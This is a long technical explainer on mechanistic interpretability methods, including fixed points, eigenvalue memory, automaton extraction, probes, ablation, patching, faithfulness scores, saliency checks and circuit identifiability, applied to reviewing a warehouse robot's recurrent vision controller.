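A fixed point is a hidden state that the recurrent update leaves unchanged under a constant input. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, showed that ordinary optimisation software can find fixed points by minimising

$$q(h)=\tfrac12\,\lVert F(h,x)-h\rVert^2$$

This is half the squared distance that the hidden state moves in one time step while the input $x$ stays the same. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak wrote it for networks that run in continuous time, but the idea also applies directly to networks that run in discrete steps. The search works like feature visualisation, except that the software adjusts a hidden state instead of an image. It starts from a hidden state that the reviewer recorded during normal operation. Different starting states can lead to different fixed points, so the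 reviewer repeats the search from hundreds or thousands of them.

A single unit is enough to see what the search finds. Take the rule

$$h(t+1)=\tanh\big(2h(t)\big)$$

The unit's state $h$ stays constant where $\tanh(2h)=h$, at 0 and about ±0.96. Near one of these fixed points $h^*$, each time step multiplies a small displacement by the slope of the update rule, which is $2(1-h^{*2})$. At 0 the slope is 2, so a displacement of 0.01 grows to about 0.02, then 0.04, and the fixed point is unstable. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so displacements shrink quickly and both points are stable. Any positive starting value ends up near 0.96 and any negative one near −0.96, so the unit stores a binary choice.

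Running the unit would not find that boundary, because from 0.3 the hidden state moves to 0.54, 0.79, 0.92 and on towards 0.96. Minimising $q$ from the same start leads to the boundary at 0. Finding unstable points is the method's main advantage, because the boundary determines how large a disturbance must be to flip the stored choice.

### Reading memory from eigenvalues

With more than one unit, the slope becomes a table called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much unit $i$ changes at the next step for a small change in unit $j$ now. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, the Jacobian only stretches or shrinks a displacement, by a factor called the eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $k$ steps, the displacement has been multiplied by $\lambda^k$. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, the fixed point is stable. If some magnitudes are above 1 and others below,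 it is a saddle, which attracts the hidden state along some directions and repels it along others. Complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs, make the hidden state spiral.

Setting $\lambda^k=e^{-k/\tau}$ gives the time constant of each direction in time steps:

$$\tau=\left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

An eigenvalue of 0.98 gives a time constant of about 50 steps. The signal along that direction fades gradually, with half gone after 34 steps and 37% left after 50, although people often say the direction holds information for 50 steps. For a controller that runs five times a second, 50 steps is ten seconds. A reviewer can compare that with the time a person might spend behind a shelf, and then check whether 37% of the original signal is still enough to keep the robot from moving.

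Small errors in an eigenvalue matter a lot near 1. An eigenvalue of 0.99 doubles the time constant to about 100 steps, and one of 1.01 means that the displacement grows. At exactly 1, the linear approximation may not show whether the fixed point is stable. The theorem that usually justifies the approximation excludes that case, as Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo note in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026). The longest memories have eigenvalues closest to 1, so the reviewer should confirm them by running the network.

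### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units trained to store three independent bits. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrived at random times on three inputs, and each of three outputs had to match the sign of the last pulse on its own input. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles, each with one unstable direction that led towards a different memory on each side. The other two had four unstable directions and had no clear role.

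To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one switch between memories and raised the size of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments. As the pulse grew, the hidden state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until it crossed over and settled in the new memory. This is much stronger evidence of the saddle's role than its position alone. The same experiment would be useful on the robot. A reviewer could gradually fade a person into the image to measure how visible the person must be to set the memory, and how much contrary evidence clears it.

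### Adding up evidence along a line

Some decisions depend on a running total rather than a few separate settings. A recurrent layer can store a total if its fixed points form a continuous line, because the hidden state can then rest anywhere along that line. Researchers call such a line a line attractor. The simplest example is $h(t+1)=h(t)+x(t)$, the one-number rule from the first section with its coefficient set to 1.

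In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found approximate line attractors in networks that read reviews word by word and classify them as positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, on each of three sets of reviews. In the LSTM they describe in most detail, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. Roughly 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve aligned with the weights that produce the final score. Words such as "amazing" pushed the hidden state one way along the curve, "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

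The linear approximation splits the effect of a single word into parts that the reviewer can measure. If the network read the input $x$ exactly $k$ steps ago, its remaining effect along one eigenvector is

$$\Delta h=\lambda^k\; r\;\big(\ell^{\top}J^{\text{inp}}x\big)$$

$J^{\text{inp}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the input, so $J^{\text{inp}}x$ is the immediate change in the hidden state. The left eigenvector $\ell$ measures how much of that change enters this direction of memory. The right eigenvector $r$ is the direction in which the hidden state moves, and $\lambda^k$ is the fraction that remains after $k$ steps. An input can change the hidden state a lot and still have little lasting effect if $\ell$ barely overlaps with that change. In the LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. The average review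 was about 175 words long, so only a few directions could carry information from the first sentence to the last.

The pattern was much the same across network types and review datasets, although one plain recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation. This consistency is encouraging, but adding up positive and negative words does not explain how a network would handle "not bad". On the Yelp reviews, the gated networks scored about two percentage points higher than a classifier that ignores word order, so they were probably doing more than adding up words. On the IMDB film reviews, that classifier beat all the recurrent networks. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) followed this up with a GRU and an artificial task, in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning for four steps. Besides the slow direction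 that held the total, the network had faster-decaying directions that matched the short effects of these two words. The original account left them out because it covered only the slowest direction. A robot's network could process a brief signal, such as a raised hand, in the same way.

The linear approximation is also a poor substitute for the network. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues used it to predict one step at a time, correcting the hidden state after each step, the error was around 10%. Without those corrections, the errors accumulated and classification became much worse. A reviewer can use the approximation to explain what the network does near a fixed point, but not to predict the hidden state over many steps.

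### Answers that have no fixed point of their own

Some recurrent networks have fewer stable fixed points than possible decisions, unlike the three-bit memory, which had one for each. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues looked for fixed points in small networks that sort spoken-style requests, such as "play this song", into seven types. The hidden states at the ends of the sentences formed seven clear clusters. But a search from over 25,000 starting states found only three stable fixed points in a GRU with 16 units. It also found three saddles with a single unstable direction and another with more. These counts changed with the type and size of the network.

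One likely reason is that the network only has to be in the right region when the sentence ends, and the sentence ends before the hidden state has time to settle. A robot's input doesn't end this way, so if its network's hidden state reaches the "person" region and then drifts towards a fixed point in the "clear" region, the robot will eventually start moving.

The clusters were also useful on a second set of requests, about air travel, in which almost 74% of the examples concerned flights. A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7% of requests correctly across 16 types, yet its F1 score for questions about meals was 0.00. (F1 combines the share of meal questions that the network found with the share of its "meal" answers that were correct.) The training data included only six questions about meals. In the hidden state, common types had their own clusters, while most of the rare ones were mixed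 together in one dense region. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed the failure on meal questions. A table of results by type would have revealed it with less work, but the clusters help explain why the network fails.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where fixed points explain even less. A hidden Markov model is a random process that switches between a few unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing various outputs. The researchers trained plain recurrent networks to reproduce the statistics of such models, giving them only random noise as input. Without noise, every network settled to the same single fixed point, rather than having a stable fixed point for each unseen state. With noise, the network's hidden state travelled around a loop, moving slowly through regions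 that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them.

Linearising around the single fixed point revealed little, so Torre and colleagues started many short runs from each location and measured how long the most likely output took to change. The average was more than eight steps in the slow regions and less than two in the crossings. They traced the crossings in one network to two groups of three units, which they called kick neurons. Larger populations accumulated the noise and pushed one group or the other over its threshold. When the team silenced the kick neurons, the hidden state stayed trapped in one slow region. Doubling their activity made the state overshoot the other region, while interfering with unrelated units did not disrupt the switching.

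These networks were small and their task was artificial, but the result suggests that a network may have memory even if setting the camera input to zero reveals only one resting state. The loop also grew with the variance of the noise. If a robot's controller worked similarly, it could behave differently with clean simulated images than with grainy images from a dim warehouse.

### Changing inputs and slow points

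Fixed points belong to a particular input, and a moving camera provides a different one at every step. Adding an input to the earlier unit shows how much this can matter:

$$h(t+1)=\tanh\big(2h(t)+x(t)\big)$$

With no input, the recurrent unit has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96. The positive one disappears when a constant input is below about −0.53, so holding the input at −0.5 preserves a stored positive choice, while holding it at −0.55 eventually erases it.

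The hidden state can take a long time to turn negative. If the unit starts at 0.96 with a constant input of −0.55, its hidden state is still at 0.60 after 20 steps and turns negative only at step 26. A 20-step test would make the memory look stable. Sussillo and Barak call the cause a ghost, because the hidden state slows down near the place where a fixed point used to be. The ghost here is at about 0.71, where $q$ has a local minimum of around 0.00004. The two studies of language networks accepted only points with $q$ below 0.00000001, so their cut-off would have excluded it. Reviewers should keep points like this one and run the network from them.

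Slow points are often good enough for the task. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which requires storing two numbers. The network had a plane of slow points with only two true fixed points, rather than a perfect plane of fixed points. Its state drifted noticeably in simulations lasting 1,000 seconds, but the drift hardly affected a trial of about 30 seconds. Drift might matter more in a robot that runs for a whole shift without resetting its hidden state. Adding random noise to the weights left the plane roughly in place but made the output drift more, so it is worth repeating the search with the weights exactly as the robot's hardware stores them.

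If the input changes in distinct phases, the reviewer can search for fixed points in each one. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) did this for a memory task with four phases: context, stimulus, memory and response. They fitted new networks to the activity of a network whose fixed points were already known, and the arrangement of fixed points in the new networks closely matched the original in each phase. For the robot, the phases might be an empty aisle, a person in view and a person behind a shelf. Jamkhandi and colleagues also point out that many different sets of weights can produce the same activity. They reduced this ambiguity by restricting the form of the weights. A reviewer who has only the robot's activity logs faces the same ambiguity and should ask for the weights.

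When the robot is driving, there may be no phases, and the hidden state may never come near a fixed point. Fixed-point analysis can still work in such cases. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, using a constant input to set the frequency. Its hidden state circled far from the fixed points, but the eigenvalues at those points still predicted the frequencies well. When the input is irregular, a more direct test is to run the network twice on the same recorded video, starting from slightly different hidden states, and check whether the hidden states converge.

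### Large hidden states

If a ConvLSTM's $c$ and $h$ each consist of 64 maps of 20×20 cells, its hidden state contains 51,200 numbers and its Jacobian has about 2.6 billion entries. That size is manageable because software can estimate the few largest eigenvalues without building the whole matrix. The number of fixed points is a bigger problem. Three bits required eight stable points. If each of the 400 cells in a map independently stored whether something was there, the layer would have 2⁴⁰⁰ stable points, or about 10¹²⁰.

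Nobody can list every possible hidden state of a convolutional recurrent layer, but since the layer reuses its weights at every position, a reviewer could study one cell with its neighbours and then check a few others. This would work if the memory stayed local, but it would be less useful if the memory depended on how objects were arranged across the whole map, or if the hidden state held something like a plan.

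The other common way to cope with size is to keep only the directions in which the hidden state varies most. Two or three directions described most of the variation in the sentiment networks, and nine described 95% of it in the air-travel network. But Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones. A direction can also account for very little variation because the event it represents is rare. If the robot almost never meets a person lying on the floor, the reviewer could discard the direction that represents one.

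### Turning a network into a finite automaton

Another way to simplify a recurrent network is to describe it as a finite automaton, which is a list of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol. An automaton for the robot might have the states "clear", "person in view" and "person hidden". With so few states, a reviewer could check every transition.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an existing algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a given sequence, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every sequence. If it does not, L\* needs a counterexample to improve the proposal.

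Because testing every sequence is impossible, Weiss and colleagues divide the continuous hidden state into a finite number of regions and compare this simplified network with the proposed automaton. Where the two disagree on a sequence, they run the real network on it. If the automaton was wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample for L\*. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse and are divided further. They report that the method produces accurate automata efficiently, even for large hidden states. However, the simplified network and the automaton can agree with each other and still differ from the real network.

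Dividing a continuous state into regions discards the differences within each region, and these can add up. For example, the earlier one-unit memory could start at 0.96 and receive two input symbols, a push of −1 and a pause of 0. Three consecutive pushes change the hidden state to 0.72, 0.42 and −0.16, which flips the stored choice. After only two pushes, a long pause returns the hidden state to 0.96. A natural automaton would have states for zero, one and two pushes and a final state for "flipped", with each push moving it forward one state and each pause moving it back one.

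That automaton is correct for both of those sequences, but it fails on two pushes followed by alternating pauses and pushes. It switches between "one push" and "two pushes" forever. In the real unit, the values after each push, starting with the second, are 0.42, 0.35, 0.22 and −0.18, so the choice flips. The automaton represents the first three values as the same state. Adding states would fix this sequence, but a smaller push or a longer pattern could cause the same problem again.

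Automata therefore suit networks that store a few well-separated choices better than networks that add up evidence along a line. Automata also need a finite set of input symbols, which camera images do not provide. Someone has to convert each image into a symbol such as "vest visible", which gives a faint vest and a clear one the same symbol.

### Networks designed to be readable

Engineers can also build the recurrent part of a network so that people can read it from the start, rather than trying to interpret one that wasn't designed to be understood. Neural circuit policies, which Mathias Lechner and colleagues published in 2020, do this by making the recurrent part very small. Their controller keeps a car in its lane with 19 recurrent units and 253 connections, in a wiring pattern inspired by the nervous system of a roundworm. The team reported that it generalised better and was more robust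 than networks orders of magnitude larger.

With 19 units, a reviewer can plot every activation on one screen, and the Jacobian has only 361 entries. But the inputs affect how quickly each unit responds, so a time constant measured on a straight road may not apply on a bend. The larger problem is that this analysis doesn't cover the image processing. Convolutional layers with far more weights turn the camera image into 32 features, and training determines what those features mean. If one feature responded to the shadow of a crash barrier instead of the lane marking, a complete account of the 19 units would show only that the steering depends on that feature. The reviewer would have to go back to sorting images and reading kernels to find out what the feature responds to.

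Liboni, Budzinski and colleagues (2023), in *Image segmentation with traveling waves in an exactly solvable recurrent neural network*, made the mathematics simple instead. Their network divides an image into separate objects, using one unit per pixel. Each unit's value is a complex number, which has a size and an angle called the phase. The update has no non-linear step:

$$x(k+1)=B\,x(k),\qquad B=\mathrm{diag}(i\omega)+\epsilon A$$

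Here $x(k)$ is the hidden state at step $k$. The vector $\omega$ contains the pixel brightnesses and $i$ is the square root of −1, so a unit's phase rotates faster when its pixel is brighter. The matrix $A$ connects each unit to others, more strongly the closer they are, and $\epsilon$ sets the overall strength of the connections. If a single unit is connected only to itself with strength 1, each step multiplies its value by 1 plus $i$ times its brightness, so its phase stays fixed at brightness 0 and turns by 45 degrees per step at brightness 1. In the full network, neighbouring units also influence each other, and waves of phase form that differ between objects.

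Since every step is the same multiplication, the hidden state after any number of steps has an exact formula:

$$x(k)=B^k x(0)=\sum_j \lambda_j^k\,\big(r_j^{\top}x(0)\big)\,v_j$$

The $\lambda_j$ and $v_j$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $B$, and $r_j^{\top}x(0)$ is how much of each eigenvector the initial state contains. Unlike the linear approximation around a fixed point, this formula has no error that accumulates over time. A reviewer can identify exactly which eigenvectors produce the wave over a particular object, and a few of them are usually enough to reproduce the pattern.

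The formula does not cover the whole system. One recurrent layer separates the objects from the background, and a threshold then disconnects the background units before a second layer separates the objects from one another. Finally, a standard clustering algorithm groups the phase patterns into objects. Liboni and colleagues chose the connection strengths by a numerical search, and the right values depend on the size of the objects. Because $B$ includes the image, every new image has its own eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The formula can therefore explain the result for a given image but cannot predict which images the system will get wrong.

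The system assigned 93% of pixels correctly in 1,000 images of two simple, non-overlapping shapes, and 86% in 1,000 images with three shapes. The tests on natural images covered only five pictures. If a robot used this network to separate a person from the shelf behind them, the reviewer could calculate every phase exactly and still find that the network had put both in the same group.

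## Testing whether an account of the network is true

A reviewer of the warehouse robot might have an account with three parts: one channel responds to high-visibility vests, the recurrent layer records that a person is present, and the stop command depends on that channel and that memory. Any part could be wrong. The available tests can be roughly ranked by how easily a false account could pass them by luck. The weakest test is correlation with a label, and the strongest is whether the account makes correct predictions about images that nobody used to form it.

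### Labels and probes

If a channel's activation is high on images with vests and low on images without them, the channel could serve as a vest detector for those images. But if every vest in the collection is on a person, and nobody appears without a vest, a channel that detects human shapes would do equally well. The reviewer needs photographs of vests on hangers and of people without vests to tell these explanations apart.

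A probe is a simple classifier that the reviewer trains to read a stated quantity from the network's activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. A common form computes

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. A probe can find information that is spread over many channels. If the probe is accurate on new images, the layer contains the information and a weighted sum can extract it.

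A network may never use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Suppose a layer has a vest channel $v$ and a daylight channel $s$, and the next layer computes the stop score as $3v+0s$. A probe for daylight would be perfectly accurate, even though $s$ has no effect on the stop score. Barez and colleagues describe many kinds of information that researchers found in activations between 2016 and 2019, and warn that we should be careful about what we conclude from its presence.

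The reviewer can check a probe's result with two easy controls. The first is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, because a probe on 512 channels can usually fit even random labels for 300 images perfectly. The second is to train it on a copy of the network with random weights. Random convolutions still preserve much of the information in an image, so a probe for daylight may succeed there too. If it does, its success on the trained network reveals little about what training produced.

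### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a component. If the robot no longer stops for people after the reviewer ablates the vest channel, the stop command depended on that channel for the images tested, or at least the damaged network could not produce the command without it.

That qualification matters because the zero or average that replaces the activation may be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives. Take a channel $c$ that is always 5, whatever the camera records, and a stop score of

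$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(v+c-5)$$

With a vest in view and $v=2$, the score is 2. Setting $c$ to zero reduces the score to 0, so $c$ looks essential to detecting people, although it carries no information. Setting $c$ to its average of 5 leaves the score unchanged, which is the right result here.

Replacing a channel's activations with their average can create a map that no real image produces, such as one with a faint activation everywhere a person stood in any of the averaged images. A third option, resampling, substitutes the activations that the network produced for a different image. These are realistic on their own, though perhaps not in combination with the network's other activations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of replacement can alter the circuit that a search finds.

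Ablation can also miss components that matter. If the stop score is the larger of two vest channels' activations, removing either channel may change nothing, while removing both disables the stop. So a reviewer who finds no effect from removing one channel should ablate groups of similar channels before calling any of them irrelevant.

### Setting a component to a chosen value

In a more demanding test, the reviewer predicts a particular change in behaviour rather than just worse performance. To test the robot's memory, the reviewer records one run in which a person walks behind a shelf and another in which the aisle is empty. At the moment the person disappears from view, the reviewer copies the hidden state from the first run into the empty-aisle run and lets the network continue. If the account is right, the robot will wait as if a person were behind the shelf. Copying in the opposite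 direction should make it drive on while the person is behind the shelf.

Activation patching copies a component's value from one run of the network into another. Restoring a component's normal value in an altered run tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour, and inserting an altered value into a normal run tests whether it is necessary. In a ConvLSTM, the reviewer has to copy both the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$, since copying only $h$ leaves the original memory in $c$. Copying just the cells around one location in the image, such as a shelf, would then test whether the memory is stored there.

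Reviewers can also use interventions to test an entire proposed algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm to some of the network's activations. They then swap the variables' values and the matching activations between pairs of inputs, and count how often the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Researchers have also scored interventions on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

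A successful intervention may work through pathways that are normally dormant. If the vest channel never exceeds 4 on photographs, setting it to 50 reveals little about how the network processes photographs, and even moderate changes can activate dormant pathways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute about this in which defenders of one method replied that its explanations still allowed people to predict and control the network. That may be enough for someone who wants to adjust a network's behaviour, but a safety reviewer also needs to know which pathways the network uses without intervention.

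### Causal scrubbing and faithfulness scores

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test a complete account of a network. The reviewer lists the differences between images that should not matter if the account is true, then swaps activations between images that differ only in those ways.

Suppose that, according to the account, the robot's stop command depends only on whether the vest channel has detected a vest. For each test image with a vest, the reviewer replaces the channel's activations with those from another randomly chosen image with a vest. For each image without a vest, the reviewer uses activations from another image without one. In channels that the account leaves out, the reviewer uses activations from any image, with or without a vest. If the account is true, the robot's decisions should be about as good as before.

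If the vest's position or clarity also matters, some of these swaps will change the decision and be evidence against the account. But the measure is usually an average, so harmful and helpful changes can cancel out. An account in which every detail of every image matters would permit no swaps, and would pass without explaining anything. A reviewer who receives a good result should therefore ask what was swapped.

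Results of such tests often appear as a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the network's behaviour the proposed circuit reproduces when other components are replaced:

$$\text{score}=\frac{y_{\text{circuit}}-y_{\text{baseline}}}{y_{\text{full}}-y_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Let $y_{\text{full}}$ be the normal output, $y_{\text{circuit}}$ the output when only the circuit keeps its normal activations, and $y_{\text{baseline}}$ the output when no part of the network keeps them. For example, suppose the stop score is $2v+u$, where $v$ is the vest channel and $u$ responds to lighting, and the proposed circuit contains only $v$. On an image with $v=3$ and $u=4$, $y_{\text{full}}$ is 10.

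| Source of replacement values | $v$ | $u$ | Circuit output | Baseline output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average over all images | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Bright, empty aisle | 0 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 2.0 |

Every row uses the same network, image and circuit. The average gives a perfect score only because this image happens to have average lighting, which hides the effect of $u$. The score of 2 is a warning, because the circuit overshoots the real output. A faithfulness score is nearly useless without its baseline and the three underlying outputs.

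Makou and colleagues found another practice that can inflate these scores. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. In tests on language models, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Makou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which circuits failed on individual inputs despite good average scores, and a well-known language circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

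### Replacing a component with code and predicting new behaviour

If people understand a component, they should be able to write a program that computes the same thing. The hand-written curve detectors for InceptionV1 are the best example so far. A reviewer can test such a program by replacing the component's output with the program's and measuring whether the network still behaves the same way. Having to write a program leaves less room for vague labels, since "responds to vests" is not enough to compute a number for a half-hidden vest in poor light.

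A pass shows that the program is an adequate substitute on the inputs tested. The original component may reach the same values in a different way, and later layers may compensate for small errors. The reviewer should therefore compare the two networks on individual images, especially those near the boundary between stopping and driving on, as well as on average.

The strongest test is to write down predictions of what the network will do on new inputs before running it on them. Some of the inputs should be ones for which the account predicts surprising behavior. For the robot, these could be a vest on a hanger, a person in a grey coat, and a person who stays behind a shelf for longer than the network's predicted memory. The predictions also need to be more accurate than simple guesses. If the robot stops for 95% of the images, always predicting "stop" will be right 95% of the time.

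If all 300 predictions about randomly chosen new images are correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the account fails on fewer than about 1% of images from the same source. This bound may not hold for images from another warehouse, and this test, like the others, will miss any fault whose trigger appears in none of the images.

### Do the pictures depend on the network?

Attribution methods produce saliency maps, which are heat maps or highlighted pixels. These maps are easy to believe because they often outline the object a person would look at. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

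"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The model test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The data test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with the original network's. If the maps hardly change, they cannot explain what the network learned in training.

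Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients at every ReLU. In the model test, its maps barely changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. They also looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network.

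With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the answer, changed almost immediately. Much of the outline came from the image itself, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. For a white digit on a black background, the background stays black whatever the gradient is. A reviewer should therefore compare the signed scores as well as the pictures.

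Later work has weakened the case for ranking methods by these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the model test depend on the data. The researchers built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. In these images, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave maps visibly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation can therefore fail the model test on one task and pass it on another.

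The tests remain in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the model test to a new image classifier and takes the large changes in its maps as a sign that the classifier uses the highlighted regions. That conclusion is too strong, because the changes show only that the maps depend on the weights, and such maps can still be wrong.

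Feature visualisation needs a different check, which is whether the network processes synthesised images as it does photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, synthesised images for the final layer of InceptionV1, where each unit represents a known class, and measured whether a synthesised "cat" activated the same channels in earlier layers as photographs of cats. For roughly the first two-thirds of the network, its activations resembled those for cat photographs no more than the activations for photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthesised image can therefore activate a unit through different channels from a photograph, even if everything in the image raises the activation, as the InceptionV1 team argued.

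Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the images that excite a channel most and least. Consider two channels that respond to a single pixel with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_1(x)=x^{10},\qquad f_2(x)=x^{0.1}$$

Two functions of an image's brightness can both be lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their visualisations are identical. Yet at a brightness of 0.5, the first gives 0.001 and the second gives 0.93. A proof extends this problem to neural networks in general. Without knowing more about the function, a reviewer who has only the two extreme images and their activations can't be guaranteed to guess correctly whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is also true if the function is known only to be convex, even though convex functions are much simpler than neural networks.

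This worst-case result does not show that visualisations of trained networks are usually misleading. Drawings, photographs and the network's weights also supported the account of the curve detectors. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. In a safety review, a synthesised image of a vest is therefore a good reason to test whether the channel detects vests, but not enough to confirm that it does.

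### When several accounts fit the same network

Even a demanding test may not leave only one account standing. The following network has four hidden units and two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and answers "yes" when $y$ is above 0.5:

$$y=\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)\big]+\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big]$$

When its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are each 0 or 1, the network computes XOR, which means it answers "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It contains two circuits that each do this on their own, so removing either one would still leave the right answer for all four input combinations. One circuit would give the account "at least one input, but not both", and the other would give "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Both accounts describe circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly.

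The two accounts stop agreeing outside those four cases. For $a=2$ and $b=0$, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2, so the network outputs "yes" and the first account is wrong. For $a=3$ and $b=1$, the brackets are −2 and 2, so the network outputs "no" and the second account is wrong. Comparing rival accounts is useful because it shows the reviewer which inputs to test next.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could support only one set of parameter values. Méloux and colleagues borrowed the term and looked for networks with only one valid explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit. The 85 perfectly accurate circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement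 them. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 different arrangements that passed every swap of the kind used to test a complete algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

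These are tiny networks with simple tasks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. They also question whether an account needs to be unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If uniqueness does matter, an account could be required to explain why the components it leaves out have no effect, which would rule out both accounts of the four-unit network. Preferring the simplest account would not identify a single one, since many were similarly complex.

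Another reply is that the circuits may look different but work the same way. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying a sequence of words, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained models to follow two different rules and confirmed that a circuit for one rule did not work for the other.

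In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that this holds more widely. Mahale searched GPT-2 small, an older language model, for a circuit that completes a sentence with the right person's name. The search used 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work, and about half of them produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. The circuits' behaviour also agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

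Part of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. With size held constant and removed from the statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. So the searches found something, but not consistently enough for two reviewers to count on reaching the same answer.

The two results may be compatible. Makou and colleagues used one search method and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale also changed the method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Changing the inputs may produce interchangeable circuits even though changing the analysis produces circuits that do different things. Each study covers only a few simple language tasks, and neither includes a convolutional or recurrent network.

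The network's confidence may also affect how dependable an account of it is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If the networks in robots are similar, accounts of them will be least dependable for close decisions, such as whether to stop for a half-hidden person.

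Early work also compares explanations without first producing them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation. The algorithm might eventually help a reviewer decide whether an account still applies after the manufacturer retrains the robot.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

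One source of disagreement is the set of images used to find the circuit. *Certified Circuits*, by Anani and colleagues, presents a method with a mathematical guarantee that its results hold under small changes to that set. The method randomly deletes some of the images, runs an existing circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A channel enters the certified circuit if the search selects it in more than a chosen share $\tau$ of runs, after a correction for sampling error. The method certifies a channel as outside the circuit if the search rejects it that often, and makes no decision about the remaining channels.

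If each image has probability $p$ of deletion, the guarantee covers up to $r$ additions, removals or replacements of images:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

In the main image experiments, $\tau$ was 0.95 and $p$ was 0.6, which gives $r=1$. A changed image can affect a run only if it survives deletion, which happens in 40% of runs. One change can therefore reduce a channel's share of the votes from 95% to no less than 55%, which is still a majority. Two changes could affect 64% of runs and reverse the vote.

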